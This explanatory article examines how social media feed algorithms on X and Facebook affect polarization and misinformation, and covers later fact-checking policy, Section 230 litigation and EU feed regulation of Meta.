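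Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. X's algorithm shows users posts from accounts they do not follow, and it favoured political activists over news organisations, whose posts appeared 58% less often than in the chronological feed. Some users who saw conservative activists this way began following them. Those activists then appear in the chronological feed too, unless the user unfollows them. To check this, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. The feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

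A null result from switching an algorithm off proves little about its past influence, because both groups in the experiment have already used it, often for years. If it changed whom they follow or what they believe, both groups bring that change into the experiment, and comparing them will not reveal it.

The same thing may have happened on Facebook, but nobody has shown that it did. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results varied with how long people had been on Facebook, though even the newer members had already used the algorithm. Facebook friendships come largely from family, school and work, so its algorithm may have been less able to change people's connections than X's is, at least before Facebook began recommending so many posts from strangers.

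Another possible explanation for the asymmetry on X is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the default. Those who choose it are older and better educated on average, and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and their results did not change, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

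The rightward direction may be particular to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argued that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which in this case happened to be conservative. On another platform or in another country, a similar algorithm might push people the other way.

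### Ranking posts to reduce hostility

Making feeds chronological or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources is an imprecise way to study polarization, because neither change targets the posts most likely to make people hostile. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostile posts directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

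Researchers built a browser extension that re-sorted people's feeds on X as they loaded, and 1,256 users completed the study during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored every political post on eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four of them made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week it moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

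People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. Users also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when the extension hid hostile posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The experiment shows that ranking can increase or reduce polarization, but not how long the effect lasts.

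Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried a similar method for six months. They assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives used bridging-based ranking, which favours posts likely to bring opposing groups together. Both promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one also demoted insults and outrage. A third, using another form of bridging, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Of the other two, one showed people posts that defied political stereotypes, and the other added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

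Taken together, the five rankings lowered affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. The effect is small, but a platform could apply such a ranking to everyone and keep it running. The only rankings with clear effects on their own were the one that added news and the version of bridging that also demoted outrage.

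A platform might be able to make its feed slightly less divisive without losing engagement, though many people assume otherwise. Piccardi and colleagues found no measurable change in time spent, likes or reposts on X, but a larger study might have found a small one. In the six-month experiment, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. So at least on X, the existing algorithm was not maximizing the time people spent there.

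But participants reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms with the new rankings, mainly when these added news or posts that defied stereotypes. Adding news was also one of the best ways to reduce polarization. Overriding users' preferences can apparently help a little, but users may not enjoy it.

Browser extensions work only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so participants still saw plenty of ordinary posts. That probably makes the measured effects too small. Participants also had to be willing to install the software, and 62% of those in the six-month study leaned Democratic. Results from X in 2023 or 2024 may not apply to Facebook in 2016, when the users, the algorithm and the political climate were different.

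A harder problem is that these experiments all changed only some individuals' feeds. Their friends kept sharing the same posts, and publishers and politicians had no reason to behave differently, as they might if a platform changed everyone's feed. No experiment on individual users could detect an effect like the policy shifts that some European parties reported after Facebook's 2018 change. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would do more good if a whole platform adopted them, because creators would then have a reason to make less divisive posts.

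Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate such collective effects with a computer model of political debate on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022. When they gave every simulated user a chronological feed, the audiences of different politicians and news outlets overlapped more, and retweets fell modestly. The model tends to overstate how separate those audiences are to begin with, and it covers only retweeting, so it can't show whether people's beliefs changed.

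## How was the article received, and what responsibility has Facebook taken since?

Journalists mostly recommended or summarised Manjoo's article, and few argued with it. By then Facebook had started relying on outside fact-checkers to judge whether stories were true, a practice it began to end in the United States in 2025. Since then courts and regulators have put more pressure on Facebook over its feed, though they have focused more on compulsive use, fraud and users' control over ranking than on false news.

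### The response in the press

Axios recommended the whole article before it was published, singling out its inside account of the fight against clickbait and calling Zuckerberg's comments "unusually reflective". It quoted a passage in which Manjoo asks Zuckerberg whether he had talked to Barack Obama about the former president's criticism of Facebook. Zuckerberg paused for several seconds, almost awkwardly, before answering that he had. TheWrap and Newser published summaries. *Facebook’s Pandora’s Box* (Lashinsky, 2017) told Fortune's readers that if they read one long article about the technology industry that week, it should be Manjoo's.

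Substantial criticism and scholarly discussion of the article are hard to find. Those who responded mostly recommended or summarized it, which is little help in judging whether Manjoo was right.

These readers saw the dilemma the article left Facebook with. Lashinsky called fixing the feed a Pandora's box, because hiring people to vet news would inevitably bring accusations of political partisanship. Breitbart used the article as evidence that Facebook's planned changes would be partisan. Newser stressed Manjoo's other warning, that Facebook might become a media company if it used more human editors. But leaving the feed alone would not have been neutral either, because popular hoaxes would have kept reaching as many people.

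Lashinsky added his own complaint, writing that removing destructive material would be very different from Facebook acknowledging that it was draining the lifeblood of professional journalism.

### Fact-checking and its end

Facebook tried to escape the dilemma by having outsiders judge the stories. It partnered with fact-checking organisations and launched "disputed" flags in mid-December 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *After being exploited by Russian troll farms, Facebook takes new steps*. Morris (2017) reported in *Facebook ‘Disputed News’ Tag Goes Live* that the tag quietly appeared to users only in early March, so it was less than two months old when Manjoo's article came out.

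The flags lasted until 20 December 2017. Lyons (2017) announced their end in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, citing academic research suggesting that a strong image such as a red flag could entrench the belief it was meant to correct. Jeff Smith, a Facebook product designer quoted in IBTimes UK's *Facebook explains why it will no longer use red 'Disputed Flags'*, gave a more practical reason: people couldn't easily tell what exactly was false, and finding out took too many clicks.

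Facebook replaced the flags with other articles on the same subject, shown next to the false story. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook launches ‘Related Articles’ to fight fake news with real news* (2017) notes that Facebook had tested this feature in April 2017, the month of Manjoo's article. Lyons reported that people shared a false story less when related articles appeared beside it than when it carried a flag, but she didn't say how much less. A drop in sharing also doesn't show that fewer readers believed the story.

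Demotion was probably the more powerful measure. Lyons wrote that a story typically lost 80% of its traffic once Facebook demoted it because of a fact-checker's rating. This is close to what Manjoo had asked for, because a demoted story drops in the feed however much people like it. Demotion also targets the incentive to invent news for advertising money, though partisans who believe a story don't have that motive.

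The 80% is Facebook's own figure, and it covers only the stories that fact-checkers reviewed. If a hoax had already spread widely before it was rated, the rating could reduce only its remaining traffic. The programme also concentrated on clearly misleading or false claims, according to PolitiFact, one of the fact-checking organisations. Many of the half-truths that worried Manjoo would not have qualified.

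According to PolitiFact, Facebook identified posts that might need checking, and the fact-checkers chose among them by their own editorial standards, did original reporting and issued a rating. Facebook then reduced the post's distribution and notified people who had shared it. The company could therefore say that it did not judge what was true, although it still decided what penalty a rating carried for the publisher.

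On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would scrap its fact-checking programme, starting in the United States, and replace it with Community Notes written by users, on the model of X (Associated Press, *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes*, 2025). Zuckerberg said the old system had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*, 2025). The company had used outside fact-checkers but still faced the accusations that Lashinsky foresaw, and Zuckerberg was now making a version of them himself.

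Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* offers two explanations for Meta's decision to stop paying fact-checkers: fear of retribution from Trump, and frustration with high error rates in Meta's systems. Those systems were largely automated and removed hate speech and other unwanted material as well as misinformation. Their mistakes are a good reason to scan fewer posts automatically, which Meta also decided to do, but a weaker reason to stop paying fact-checkers. Meta also complained that the fact-checkers had broadly failed to improve trust in its platforms. That may be true, but a programme can cut the reach of false stories without making anyone trust Facebook more.

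Community Notes let users add context beside a post but, unlike fact-checkers' ratings, don't change how many people see it. In the United States, Meta therefore gave up using fact-checks to limit a post's reach, the measure for which it had claimed the largest effect.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Long before that, Facebook's leaders had said they would rather not make such decisions alone. Zuckerberg called for "a more active role for governments and regulators" in March 2019. In October 2021, after Haugen leaked the company's internal documents, Clegg said Facebook was open to amending Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. CJR's *What would an effective social-media regulator look like?* (2021) reports both statements and the doubts they raised. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission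 who supports a new digital regulator, warned that companies often proclaim principles while quietly working to weaken the rules that would implement them.

Manjoo was suspicious of the offer too. In a column that month, *Facebook Is Bad. Fixing It Rashly Could Make It Much Worse*, Manjoo argued that weakening Section 230 could strengthen Facebook, because only giant companies could afford to operate while facing so many lawsuits over users' posts. Smaller sites would have to police their users heavily. Manjoo thought it was no coincidence that Facebook welcomed reform while Etsy and Tripadvisor were nervous about it.

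The column's main target was the Health Misinformation Act, a bill by the Democratic senators Amy Klobuchar and Ben Ray Luján. The bill would remove platforms' legal immunity if they failed to crack down on false health information during a public health emergency, and the secretary of health and human services would decide what counted as false. Manjoo pointed out that a year earlier, the president who appointed the secretary had ridiculed face masks, and worried that a future secretary might classify discussions of abortion or birth control as false health information.

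This rested on a constitutional argument from Daphne Keller, who directed a programme on platform regulation at Stanford. As Manjoo reports it, the First Amendment, rather than Section 230, gives companies their freedom to moderate posts. Congress can't require them to ban legal speech, which includes most health misinformation. Keller argues that a rule against amplifying such posts would burden speech even if nothing were deleted, and that the Supreme Court examines burdens on speech as strictly as bans. Even an incentive to adopt particular speech standards might be unconstitutional. If she is right, Congress cannot make Facebook demote false stories, although Facebook may choose to.

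The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who was working with Haugen, saw more room for regulation. He suggested that courts might accept rules that don't depend on a post's content, such as a limit on how many times people can reshare it. This limit would apply equally to a hoax and its correction, which makes it easier to defend legally but means it would also restrict useful posts. The 2020 experiment that removed reshares had a similar drawback, since people knew less about the news as a result.

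Keller, Lessig and Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230, agreed that Congress should first appoint a commission with the power to make technology companies explain how their platforms work. Keller admitted that the idea was "kind of unsatisfying". Manjoo agreed, but preferred a commission to acting haphazardly.

Since then, the courts have done more than Congress to change the law, according to Techdirt's *section 230*, a collection of posts from a site that strongly defends the statute. The collection objects to decisions such as *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which a federal appeals court treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech and therefore outside Section 230. The more firmly a platform claims its ranking as its own expression, which the First Amendment would protect, the harder it is to claim that it only carries other people's speech. Techdirt's *Yes,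 Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) rejects the distinction between hosting a post and recommending it.

Meta lost a ruling on a different point on 10 August 2026. About 2,400 lawsuits accuse social media companies of making their products addictive, and Meta had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to stop them. The court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the appeal at this stage, because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the court did not decide whether Section 230 covers the claims themselves. A trial in which four states were seeking $1.4 trillion from Meta was due to begin eight days after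 the ruling.

Techdirt considers this far more than a technicality because it sees the main value of Section 230 as getting baseless cases thrown out early. A small site may be unable to afford a trial, even one it would win. Meta can afford one, so even without a new law from Congress, the ruling could create the imbalance that Manjoo feared in 2021.

Meta has also lost a case before a Los Angeles jury, which found it and Google responsible for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta wants the verdict overturned, arguing that she was addicted to what other people had posted, not to the platforms. That defence is hard to reconcile with the fact that Meta's software chose which of those posts to show her.

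Two Rohingya women have brought a suit closer to Manjoo's subject than these addiction cases, which don't depend on whether the posts were true. The women allege that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages during the genocide in Myanmar, and they have asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that Meta opposes the request, maintaining that the court need not reconsider its reading of Section 230.

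### Privacy, transparency and the European rules

For a second column, *But what should we actually do about Facebook?*, published in November 2021, Manjoo (2021) asked more than a dozen experts for ideas. Manjoo wrote that government rules on content "give me the creeps" and thought that breaking up the company faced steep legal hurdles. Manjoo supported strong privacy and transparency rules.

The privacy rules would limit the personal data that Facebook collects and uses, which would hurt its targeted advertising business. Manjoo described a draft transparency law by Nathaniel Persily of Stanford that would make large platforms give outside researchers data on what users see and how they engage with it. Manjoo could think of few downsides to it. The later dispute over Meta's emergency changes to News Feed in 2020 supports the proposal.

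Opposing speech rules is consistent with the 2017 article, in which Manjoo wanted Facebook to consider overriding its users, something a company may do but a government generally may not. But opposing such rules leaves the decision with Zuckerberg, and in the same column Manjoo called it intolerable for one man to hold so much power. Transparency would let the public see how Zuckerberg used that power but would not reduce it.

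The newsletter Calm Down Ben welcomed the column but objected that almost none of the proposals would change the feed itself. Facebook would make less money without its advertising data, but users would still see the posts that infuriate them. The newsletter was more hopeful that people would slowly learn to take social media less seriously. It also warned journalists against demanding specific changes, because Facebook's response to the criticism after 2016, its 2018 algorithm, had made things worse.

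The objection works against privacy rules that cover only advertising, but feed algorithms also use personal data, and the European Union regulates that use directly. Article 38 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, meaning one that does not rank posts by what the system has learned about the user. Article 27 requires the choice to be easy to reach, and Article 25 bans manipulative design, as Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design*.

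Meta offered a feed without profiling, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps switched them back to the profiled feed whenever they opened a new session or changed sections. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued in September 2025. On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed and make the option easy to access, reasoning that repeatedly asking people to choose wears them down. Meta objected that the work would take six to twelve months. It made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users had to wait longer.

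On appeal, Meta mainly disputed whether the case was urgent. It stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the law, saving that argument for separate proceedings. It lost again in March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), kept the penalty at €100,000 for each day of non-compliance but doubled the maximum to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and Fabbri notes that if it wins, Dutch users could go back to the version that the rest of the EU has.

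Meta maintained that European regulators, not national courts, should settle the matter. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises Meta because Meta's European company is in Dublin. On 5 May 2026 it opened investigations into Facebook and Instagram over the same feed option (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). If it finds a violation, it can fine Meta up to 6% of turnover.

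A lasting choice gives users real control, but it may do little about misinformation. In the 2020 experiment, people with a chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Switching can also mean losing other app functions. Bits of Freedom complained about this, but the Dutch courts did not rule on it because the group had attached no claim to the complaint. Fabbri wonders whether people who get more control over their feeds will use it.

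European authorities have gone further over advertisements. On 17 September 2026 a German court held Meta liable for third parties' fake investment advertisements because of how its advertising algorithms operate. Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, objects that platforms should be liable only for what they know about, and that the authorities should pursue the fraudsters. Yet the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta did too little even about a risk it had already identified. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), issued on 3 December, reports millions of scam advertisements and billions of views, and describes the problem as largely unchanged over four annual risk reports.

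For ordinary posts, the most far-reaching demand came on 10 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". It is acting because compulsive use harms users' wellbeing, but changing how posts are ranked would also affect false stories. The Commission has not specified which predictions should count for less or what should replace them.

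According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta found to breach EU laws with ‘addictive’ Instagram, Facebook designs* (2026), Meta disagrees with the finding and argues that it overlooks the steps the company has taken to protect teenagers. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) considers the finding's legal basis contestable and its purpose partly symbolic. Meta can still respond before the Commission decides whether to confirm the breach.
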